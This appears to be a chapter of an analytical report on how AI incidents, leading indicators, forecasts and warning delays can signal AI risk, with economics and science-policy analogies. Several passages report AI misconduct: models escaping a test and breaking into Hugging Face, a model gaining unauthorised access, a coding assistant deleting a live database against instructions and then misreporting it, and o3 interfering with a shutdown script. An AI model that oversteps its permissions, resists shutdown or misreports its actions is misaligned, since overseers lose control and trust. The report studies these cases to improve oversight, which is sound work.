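The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A loss of control that injures one person is also reportable. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) applies the catastrophic-risk threshold to the whole reporting duty, which makes the law sound narrower than it is.

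Still, three of the four categories require actual harm. The committee's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some of them this way to meet opponents' concerns. If a criminal group copies the weights of a frontier model, for example, the developer has no duty under the relevant category to report the theft until somebody gets hurt, though a warning system would need the report on the day of the theft.

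In July 2026 a serious incident became public because the companies involved chose to disclose it, not because this law required them to. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had detected a break-in by an unusually automated attacker. It had already gone to the police, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside SB 53.

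Even a company willing to report incidents can misclassify them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A count of misalignment incidents made in July might therefore have omitted the most important one of the year.

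*How Innovative Are Innovations?* argues for measuring how innovative something is separately from its impact, because otherwise nobody can study how the two are related. An AI incident report could likewise record what the model did separately from the harm that followed. The amount of harm depends partly on luck and on how well the victim had prepared. A model that breaks out of a secure test and harms nobody may be a much more important warning than a large fraud that uses an old chatbot.

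Several governments are trying to obtain more incident reports. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting laws. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but they are not yet law. Californian bills usually take effect the following January, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply only from 2028.

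The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
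- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a reportable incident, like most of California's, is based on harm that has already happened.

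### How the record can rise while harm falls

The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting.

The chance of reporting here is the chance that someone reports an incident once it has been noticed. Suppose that monitoring and reporting rules both improve between two years:

| | Actual incidents | Chance of detection | Chance of reporting | Recorded incidents |
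|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Later year | 500 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 |

Recorded incidents rise fivefold while the true number halves. The harm also halves if the average incident is equally bad in both years. A newspaper that had only the last column would report a surge in AI accidents. Mistaking a falling count for improved safety is more dangerous, because a company's count also falls when it cuts its monitoring.

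Detection was patchy in 2026 even at leading companies. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored what agents did on its coding platform, but that models being evaluated ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. Booth also writes that a researcher having lunch in a park got an email from Anthropic's Mythos model, which is how the company discovered that the model had gained unauthorised access.

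A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by planting violations in its own systems, as in the sabotage experiment that Chan and colleagues suggest. If its monitors catch 20 out of 50, the chance of detection is about 0.4, at least for violations of that kind.

Another method comes from biologists who count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one incident record has 100 entries, a second has 80, and 20 incidents appear in both, the estimated total is

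100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400.

Between them the records contain 160 different incidents, so about 240 would be missing from both. The estimate assumes that getting into one record doesn't make an incident more likely to get into the other. Two databases built from the same newspapers clearly violate this assumption. They overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low.

Comparing a news database with companies' confidential reports would work better, since the two sources are more independent. But outsiders won't be able to do this in California, because the state's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. The Office of Emergency Services could match the records itself and publish only the estimate.

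Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, show the detection problem on a large scale. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. A flaw exists from the day a programmer writes it, so recording it doesn't make the software less safe, and developers can repair it once they know about it. Much of the rise therefore comes from better detection.

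The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. If AI had only been finding flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have dropped by about half. Attackers may also be using AI, or security firms may have become better at noticing attacks. The number of exploited flaws is the better warning sign because it is closer to harm, though it also depends on detection.

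Analysts also need to adjust AI incident counts for how much people use AI. If agents work ten times as many hours as last year and cause half as many incidents per hour, the total rises fivefold even though each agent has become safer. The rate is therefore better evidence about the models, though the total still matters to potential victims.

### Whether incidents can warn of something worse

An incident can be a leading indicator only of other, usually larger, incidents, because its own victims have already been harmed. Safety engineers therefore collect near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

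NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a good reason to report their mistakes. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are mainly useful because they describe how things went wrong.

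Minor incidents are useful as a warning only if they have the same causes as major ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Falls and cuts have little to do with the faults that make a refinery explode. Similarly, if chatbots gave fewer rude or biased replies one year, a regulator would learn almost nothing from that about whether models can escape their developers' control.

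How much warning near misses give also depends on how many of them reach the record. Suppose near misses are k times as common as disasters, and both happen at random at steady rates. If d is the chance of detection and r the chance of reporting, the chance that a disaster comes before the first recorded near miss is

1 / (1 + k × d × r).

If k is 100 and every near miss is recorded, that chance is about 1 per cent. With the earlier year's figures from the table, d × r is 0.02 and the chance rises to about 33 per cent. With the later year's figures, it is about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the value of k for AI, and it may well change as models become more capable, but better reporting lowers the chance whatever the value of k.

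Recording near misses also doesn't help if nobody acts on them. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The employee who spoke to Booth said related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. An outside body with access to those reports might have asked harder questions.

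The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to make such signs more systematic. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches. Analysts first list the things an enemy would probably do before an attack, and then look for evidence of them. In this method an "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, rather than a statistic, and an "indication" is evidence that it has occurred. The list for AI has seven indicators, including deception, resistance to being shut down, and attempts to obtain resources without permission. The indications then determine a warning level:

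| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and corrective measures don't work |

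The levels are hard to apply, as incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database shows. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. This was an isolated incident in real use, which suggests level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify three indicators in it, as well as concealment and harm, all of which appear under level 4. They take no position on which level the world has reached.

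Their reading of the case is also open to doubt. They see signs of scheming and self-preservation, but language models often produce convincing falsehoods when something goes wrong, without any plan behind them. This makes a model's behavior harder to interpret than an enemy general's, because an intelligence analyst can assume that the general has intentions.

The Cold War method also relied on armies having to move troops and fuel before they could invade. Nobody knows whether a loss of control over AI must go through similar stages. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think it is more likely to develop gradually, but they accept that it could happen in unforeseen ways and that the systems involved may already be in wide use by level 4.

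Controlled experiments avoid part of the counting problem because researchers know how many trials they ran. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 79 out of 100 trials. Incident databases cannot provide such a rate. But a model may recognise such an experiment as a test, and a model that hides its actions well will leave fewer incidents to find. As models improve, the chance of detection could fall, so a year with few reported incidents could be a bad sign.

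## How early a warning is: lead time, publication delay and revision

A near miss at an AI company is a useful warning only if someone hears about it in time to act. Economists have worked on the problem of timely warning since the 1930s, because governments and firms want to know about a recession before it starts. Their experience is probably the best guide to how much notice a statistic can give and how easily people overestimate it.

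### Indicators that lead, coincide and lag

Economists classify indicators by when they change relative to the economy as a whole. Building permits are a leading indicator, because builders apply for them months before hiring bricklayers. Coincident indicators, such as employment and industrial production, change at about the same time as the economy. Lagging indicators change later, such as the average length of unemployment, which often keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

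A figure can lead one event and lag another. A model's score on a hacking test coincides with its hacking ability, leads any crimes people commit with the model, and lags the purchase of the chips that trained it. So nobody can measure an indicator's lead time until a regulator has decided which event it should warn of.

Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American institute, published the first list of leading indicators in 1938. Their 1946 book *Measuring Business Cycles* explains how they measured leads:

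1. They took a monthly series, such as pig iron production, and marked its peaks and troughs.
2. They found the dates around which the peaks and troughs of many series clustered, and treated these as the turning points of the whole economy.
3. They measured the gap between the two. A series that peaks in March, when the economy peaks in September, leads by six months.
4. They averaged the gaps over many cycles.

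The method needs no explanation of why one series turns before another. Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, thought this was its main fault. Burns and Mitchell had picked seven series for close study, including pig iron and orders for railway freight cars, and justified the choice in a few lines. Koopmans argued that nobody can tell which series are relevant without some idea of how consumers and firms behave. Because habits, technology and policy change, a regularity that nobody has traced to its causes is "an instrument of unknown reliability" and is no help in predicting what a new policy would do.

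In one example from the book, pig iron production and freight car orders recovered before the rest of the economy in early cycles, but this lead disappeared in later ones. Koopmans suspected that slower growth explained some of the change, because Burns and Mitchell had not removed the long-run trend before marking the turning points. Either way, a forecaster who relied on freight car orders would have lost the warning without knowing why.

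Koopmans also stated the obvious reply, that a regularity will last as long as the behaviour behind it does, whether or not anyone understands that behaviour. A sailor can use a falling barometer to prepare for a storm without knowing any physics. The economist Rutledge Vining defended Burns and Mitchell in 1949, and Koopmans answered. Hongo's *T.C. Koopmans, “Measurement without Theory” (1947)* traces their debate back to the original review. Forecasters went on using leading indicators. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* gives the modern case for them, that a large set of series chosen with little theory may capture relations that a small model leaves out. The danger is overfitting, in which a forecaster mistakes coincidences in past data for real patterns.

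The trend in METR's time horizons is the kind of regularity Koopmans criticised. It may well be good enough to forecast next year's models, but a government could not use it to estimate how much a cap on computing power would slow progress, because it does not include compute. Tadepalli's equation for the pace of software progress does include compute and is closer to what Koopmans wanted, but its exponents are rough guesses.

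### Why the leading index looked better in hindsight

The US government combined several leading indicators into a single index, which newspapers reported every month. The index seemed to work very well on a chart of past decades. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) asked in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* whether it would have worked for someone using it at the time.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate, then revise it as they receive late answers and find mistakes. Earlier tests of the index had used the revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch instead collected the figures that had been available in each month. For each month in turn, they fitted a forecasting equation to those figures alone and made a forecast. These forecasts were substantially worse than those in tests with revised data. The index hardly helped to forecast industrial production.

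Suppose the index for May first came out at 100 and the agency later revised it to 97. Twenty years later, a researcher using the revised data sees a fall in May, just before a recession, that was not in the figures a forecaster had in June.

A second reason is that the compilers kept changing the list of series. If they dropped series that had failed to signal the last recession and added ones that would have signaled it, the new index would fit the past well even if it could not predict future recessions. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that this had happened.

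McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, disputed this. They worked for the Conference Board, the business research group that had taken over the index, so they had a stake in the answer, but they also knew how its compilers had made their choices. The list of indicators had gone through six major revisions since 1938. By their account, most changes were made because a series had ended or got worse, or because a better one had been found. When they retested the index using growth rates instead of levels and a broader measure of the economy as the target, they found that it improved real-time forecasts. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found that the index also helped to predict the growth of industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009.

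So the index probably has some real predictive power, though less than the old charts suggested. McGuckin and Ozyildirim concede that they cannot rule out that the index was partly fitted to past data. The list of series adopted in 1996 removed two false signals of recession from the historical record, but it also cut the average lead before the same six recessions from 12 months to nine. The amount of warning an index appears to have given in the past therefore depends partly on which series were chosen in its latest revision.

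AI measures already have a short history of revision. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 in March after finding a mistake in the curve-fitting. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that correction equals about one month of progress. Changes to the tasks can matter more. When METR replaced its task set in January 2026, it found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. It also couldn't compare growth over the whole period, because it had not re-tested most of the oldest models.

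Testing in 2030 whether time horizons gave useful warning will require the figures as METR first published them. METR still has its original 2025 calculations and data online, so this test is possible. Selection will be harder to correct for. The time horizon became famous partly because its points fell on a neat line, but researchers have made hundreds of AI benchmarks, so at least one measure was likely to do that by chance.

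### Usable warning

A long lead is worth little if the figures come out late. The warning that people can use is

usable warning = lead time − (time to publish + time to decide + time to act).

The Conference Board's index peaks about nine months before a recession, on average. Because a single fall may be noise, a common rule of thumb is to wait for three monthly falls in a row. The third figure comes out about a month after the month it covers, so the warning arrives about four months after the peak, leaving about five months before the recession. A central bank can change interest rates in that time, although the change may take another year to have its full effect. A parliament that has to design and pass a spending programme may well be too late.

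Science statistics are much slower. Statistics Canada's final R&D figures come out almost two years after the year they cover. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and an American applicant who doesn't file abroad can keep it secret until the office grants the patent. Citations take longer still, and analysts often wait two or three years before using them to judge a paper and five or more before using them to judge a patent.

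These delays did little harm because research budgets change slowly. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon of the best AI models doubles every 3.6 months, and at that speed the same delays hide most of what has happened. A quantity that doubles every T months grows during a delay of D months by a factor of

2^(D/T).

| Delay | Growing 5% a year | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
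|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.02 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.05 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 1.08 times | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 1.10 times | 11 times | 102 times |

If AI figures came out as slowly as patent applications, the time horizon would double five times before anyone saw them, and they would describe models with one thirty-second of the current horizon. Current models would not necessarily be 32 times as dangerous as those models, since nobody knows how danger grows with the horizon.

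The same formula shows how early an alarm has to go off. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before models reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. Publishing the figure takes three months, and deciding and acting take another six. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7 times, in those nine months, so the alarm has to go off at 28 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the alarm could go off at 66 hours.

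The doubling time is uncertain. Metavert reports that METR's fit as of October gave 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. Over that range, the change during a 12-month delay is between fivefold and elevenfold. A cautious government would use the fastest plausible rate, and so would sometimes act several months earlier than it needed to.

### Where the time goes in AI

The delay in a warning begins when a model gains a capability, which is usually before its release. Developers use new models themselves while they finish testing them. For AI R&D automation this internal use is the main concern, because a model can speed up research without being released. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months and an outside group publishes its evaluation six weeks after release. The public figures are then four and a half months old when they appear, and the horizon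 of the best models will have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in that time.

Testing before release gives earlier warning, though publication can still take time. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, based on access to the model and some information from the company. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can mark, and thought it unlikely, though not certain, that the model could fully automate AI R&D. It published these observations on 9 November and referred readers to a broader assessment it had since finished, which used much more of Anthropic's internal information. The 47-day delay is very short by the standards of official statistics, but the horizon of the best models can grow by about a third in that time.

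Tests done after release can take longer or never happen, because METR can't measure every model. In October, Metavert found that METR listed three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, without a time horizon. Such a gap may be harmless if METR measures the next model, but a warning system that depends on a trend needs recent measurements more than old ones.

Stanford's AI Index comes out each spring and covers the previous year, so an incident from January may not appear in its incident count for about fifteen months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. It recommends following several indicators in real time, much as financial traders do. It also suggests developments that should make governments rethink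 their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

Even that sign is ambiguous. In March 2026 Cotra thought AI agents could already do some extremely well-specified software jobs worth more than a hundred hours of human work. One example was building a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. On METR's less precisely specified tasks, the same models could do only about 12 hours of human work. An official deciding whether AI could do "multiweek" projects could have defended either answer.

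Even a real-time indicator may not give enough warning if the decision is slow. A company can stop a release in a day, but a legislature may need a year or more to act, so the same indicator may give the company plenty of warning and the legislature none. Legislatures can avoid this by deciding in advance what will happen when the indicator reaches a given value.

### Canaries

Watching for the abilities that a dangerous system would need first can give a longer lead time. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, call these abilities canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because bad air affected them sooner than people. In their method, experts list milestones on the way to an event, draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it, and pick out the milestones that lead to many others or that every route must pass through.

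For example, experts might decide that the main obstacle to manipulating voters with chatbots is that people notice they are talking to a machine and leave. They would then ask which advances in language processing would make the bots more convincing, and in what order they are likely to come. A regulator could watch for the first of these advances instead of waiting for a rigged election.

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that performs as well as an average adult at economically useful thinking. They used interviews with 25 experts about what AI still lacked, and drew the arrows themselves. Three candidates came out:

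- representations that separate the parts of a situation, so that a system can put new values into an old pattern
- flexible memory, which a system can store, reuse and update
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as numbers or intentions

This answers Koopmans's complaint, because the map gives a reason why one thing should come before another. But the warning depends on the arrows being right. AI might reach the event by a route that nobody drew, in which case the canary would give no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone call their own map far from definitive. They also note that the method assumes some delay between milestones, and that progress after a canary could be very rapid.

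The three candidates are also weak as alarms because they are hard to date. Nobody could say when AI systems acquired flexible memory, for example, because language models got better at using stored information gradually, and experts still disagree about how good they are. Narrower canaries would work better, such as "a model has found and exploited an unknown flaw in widely used software without help." That event would have a date, and it clearly comes before large-scale automated hacking.

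Publishing canaries can do harm, because a good map of what AI still needs is also a research plan and may bring about the event they warn of sooner. Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits outweigh this risk. That is plausible for a map as coarse as theirs, but much less so for a detailed one.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts can add lead time if they are accurate enough. The broadest ones, of when AI will match people at everything, have been very unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. A year earlier, it had been 2060. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the median moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same year. Such forecasts are of little use for timing because they can change by 48 years in one year, or by 69 years with the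 wording of the question.

The journal version of that survey came out in October 2025, about two years after researchers answered the questions. A preprint had been available since early 2024, but the survey was still the most recent of its size when RAND's researchers wrote in early 2026.

Forecasts with a near date and a definite measure have done better:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
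| Bug-fixing test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Same test, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November 2026 |

The two forecasts about bug-fixing were both too high. They were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The mid-2025 forecast comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares that scenario with what happened. The other forecast is the average of a public survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the same survey were too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress, but notes that people who expect dramatic change are more likely to publish a prediction.

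In January, Cotra forecast time horizons with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Judging by METR's November update, the first forecast was too low and the second may turn out too high, though METR had changed its tasks and the year was not yet over. At 3.6 months per doubling, the gap between 24 and 40 hours is less than three months of progress. That is a good forecast by most standards, but a three-month error could still leave a government with no usable warning.

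Other forecasts in the same January set were also too low, especially in mathematics. The forecast chance of AI producing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal by the end of 2026 was 20 per cent. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, although people still doubted whether AI could write the papers well enough. Progress in organising events and making videos was roughly as predicted.

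People can disagree about whether a forecast was right even when they can observe the events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Two weeks later, Naam calculated that the task lengths in AI 2027 were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work.

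Both could be right, because one compares the speed of research and the other compares the length of real tasks. But they would lead a government to opposite decisions. Forecasters erred in both directions in 2025 and 2026, so a government can't correct for their errors by adding or subtracting a year. It can reasonably expect forecasts of specific test results a year ahead to be wrong by some months, and forecasts of the real-world effects of those results to be much less accurate.

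### False alarms and misses

A warning system can fail by raising an alarm when nothing is coming or by staying silent when something is. Making it more sensitive reduces misses and adds false alarms. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs, and weather forecasters have a simple rule for it. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting has an expected benefit of p × L, so it pays when

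p > C/L.

Suppose that delaying a model by three months costs $2 billion and would prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2 per cent. If the delay would prevent only half of the damage, L, the loss prevented, is $50 billion and the chance has to be above 4 per cent.

This means that a good alarm will usually be false. If someone acts whenever the chance of danger is just over 2 per cent, about 49 out of 50 alarms will be false, but acting will still have been the right choice each time. A test also doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags nine of them along with 50 harmless ones. Only 15 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, but that is far above the 2 per cent threshold.

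Cremer and Whittlestone would rather devote slightly too many resources to canaries that turn out to mean nothing than miss an important one. The rule supports them, because watching a canary takes few resources. It doesn't justify treating every canary as a reason to halt AI development, because the losses from a halt would be enormous. A sensible plan has several alarms, which trigger extra testing at a low probability of harm and a pause only at a much higher one.

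The rule also explains why a company and a government can reach different decisions from the same evidence. If the company would bear only $10 billion of the $100 billion loss, its C/L is 20 per cent, so it would go ahead at a 10 per cent risk. A government that counted everyone's losses would stop it.

People stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, so each false alarm makes the next true one less useful. The formula omits this effect. It also omits the option decision-makers often have to wait for better evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only while some usable warning time remains, so it is a poor strategy when the measured quantity doubles every few months.

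### When the event has never happened

Economists could measure the lead of their index because recessions keep happening, although the nine-month average comes from just six of them. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate how far in advance any indicator would change, or how many catastrophes it would miss.

False alarms are only slightly easier to count. If a government delays a model and nothing terrible happens, the alarm may have been false or the delay may have worked, and finding out which would require releasing the model.

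The absence of catastrophes puts a limit on the risk. If n independent trials have produced no disaster, the risk per trial is probably below about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the highest risk that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. After 100 frontier models without one, the limit would be about 3 per cent per model. But the calculation assumes that the next model resembles the last hundred, and people worry about the next model because it will be more capable.

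The p in the cost rule is therefore a judgement, and reasonable people's estimates of it differ by far more than a factor of ten. When C/L is 2 per cent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent will disagree about whether to act, and no existing record can show which of them is right.

Smaller events can supply some of the missing data. Researchers could record when a model first carries out a certain kind of cyberattack in a test and when criminals first use AI to do the same. Twenty such pairs of dates would give a rough distribution of lead times for cybercrime. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face provides one short lead time, since the company had seen warning signs only weeks before. These lead times may not apply to a catastrophe with different causes, as the refinery at Texas City showed. Arguing that the causes would be the same requires the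 kind of theory Koopmans asked for.

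## What happens to a measure when people are rewarded for it

A lead time estimated from past data holds only while people keep producing the data in the same way. Once a firm's tax bill or a scientist's promotion depends on a figure, the firm or scientist has a good reason to change it. Governments have often tied money and careers to science statistics, so there is plenty of evidence of how people respond.

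### Two laws and three kinds of behaviour

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued in his writing on monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

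The best-known version is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This is stronger than what Goodhart or Campbell wrote. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, so a measure can get worse under pressure and still be useful. The paraphrase also leaves out the other half of Campbell's law, that chasing a number can damage the activity being measured. If teachers drill pupils for a test, the scores become a poor guide to learning, and the pupils may also learn less.

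Neither law explains what people actually do. They have at least three options, which need different remedies:

| | What people do | Example from research | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Report an unchanged activity under another category | A firm books office costs as R&D | A developer books capabilities work as safety work |
| Diverted effort | Do more of what the measure counts and less of other things | Scientists write more papers and take less care over each | A developer trains a model on the kind of question a benchmark contains |
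| Selective reporting | Measure several times and publish the best result | A laboratory publishes only the trial that worked | A developer tests 20 versions and publishes the top score |

An auditor with access to the accounts can catch relabelling but would find nothing wrong with diverted effort, because the figures are accurate and the work is real. Anyone who checks only the published figures will miss selective reporting, since each figure may be true.

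### Relabelling for a tax cut

The best evidence on relabelling comes from China's InnoCom programme. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the programme using tax returns. After a reform in 2008, most firms paid 25 per cent tax on their profits, but firms that qualified as high-tech paid 15 per cent. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D: 6 per cent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 per cent for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3 per cent for larger ones.

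Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million. It spends 8.4 million on R&D, which is 2.8 per cent of sales, and needs to spend 9 million, or 3 per cent, to qualify for a lower tax rate. If its accountant moves 0.6 million of office expenses into the R&D column, the profit stays the same and the tax falls from 7.5 million to 4.5 million, so the firm saves 3 million without doing any more research. Spending another 0.6 million on real research would also leave it about 2.5 million better off. A firm that reports exactly 3 per cent may therefore have increased its research or only reclassified its expenses.

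Chen and colleagues first measured how strongly firms responded:

1. They counted how many firms reported each ratio of R&D to sales.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, where the tax cut should make no difference.
3. They used the curve to estimate how many firms would have reported each ratio near the threshold if there had been no tax cut.
4. They compared the average ratio in the real and estimated counts.

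There were fewer firms than expected just below the 3 per cent threshold and a spike at it, a pattern economists call bunching. Without the tax cut, the number of firms should fall smoothly as the ratio rises, because nothing else is special about 3 per cent. Among large firms near the threshold, reported R&D in 2011 was about 25 per cent higher than it would have been without the tax cut.

The tax cut is almost certainly the cause. Each size group had a spike only at its own threshold. Before the reform, every firm faced a threshold of 5 per cent, and the spike was there. Large foreign-owned firms, which had a separate tax break until 2008, started bunching only after they lost it.

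Bunching shows that firms responded, but not whether they did more research. Chen and colleagues tested this using Chinese accounts, which list R&D as part of administrative expenses. If firms were relabelling other administrative expenses as R&D, those expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold. Among large firms, they fell by 0.8 per cent of sales, more than a quarter of the R&D spending needed to qualify.

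Using a model of firms' choices, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2 per cent of all the R&D these firms reported was relabelled. The relabelled share of the increase in reported R&D must be higher. In the same model, the median firm that responded raised its real R&D by 16.4 per cent. If a firm reported 100 million yuan, about 24 million was relabelled and 76 million was real, compared with about 65 million of real R&D without the tax cut, so roughly two thirds of the increase was relabelled. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. An earlier draft of the study (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) put relabelling at only 30 to 37 per cent of the increase, but the published article replaced those estimates.

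Some of the drop in other expenses may be legitimate, because a firm that hopes for a tax cut has a reason to start recording research that it had always done but never listed separately. When Chen and colleagues assumed that this explained a quarter of the drop, their other results hardly changed.

The firm at the tenth percentile relabelled about 4 per cent of its reported R&D, and the one at the ninetieth about 42 per cent, so a statistician can't correct the figures by taking 24 per cent off every firm's total. Relabelling was easy in small amounts but quickly got harder, so it worked best for firms that were already close to the threshold. An AI company that has to publish how it uses its compute would also find borderline projects the easiest to reclassify, and Dean and Larsen think this could happen without anyone intending to deceive.

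### Patents, authors and citations

Chinese provinces began to subsidise patents around 1999 by refunding fees and sometimes paying a bonus. Subsidies make inventors more likely to patent their inventions, which raises the patent count. They also reward applicants who split one invention into three narrow patents. Dang and Motohashi estimated in 2015 that subsidies had raised Chinese patent counts by more than 30 per cent. They also found that the counts still rose and fell with firms' R&D, so the measure had become less accurate but not worthless. In 2021 the government told local authorities to phase out the subsidies.

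Authorship is also easy to relabel. Italy's assessment of research from 2004 to 2010 asked universities for up to three publications per professor and took off half a point for each missing one. It did not consider how many authors a paper had. A university could therefore avoid the penalty next time if productive professors let unproductive colleagues add their names. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018), in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior*, looked at professors who had published nothing in those seven years but did publish between 2012 and 2016. At some universities, an unusually large share of these professors' papers had only authors from the same university. Gift authorship would produce this pattern, but so would a department's sensible decision to start helping its weaker members.

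From 2012, Italy also required scientists who wanted to become professors to pass a national qualification that used three figures: their number of articles, the number of citations to their work, and their h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each. Candidates normally had to beat the median of current professors on two of the three figures before a committee would consider them. Citations to one's own papers counted in full, so a candidate with ten papers cited at least 11 times each and an eleventh cited 10 times could raise their h-index from 10 to 11 by citing the eleventh paper once more.

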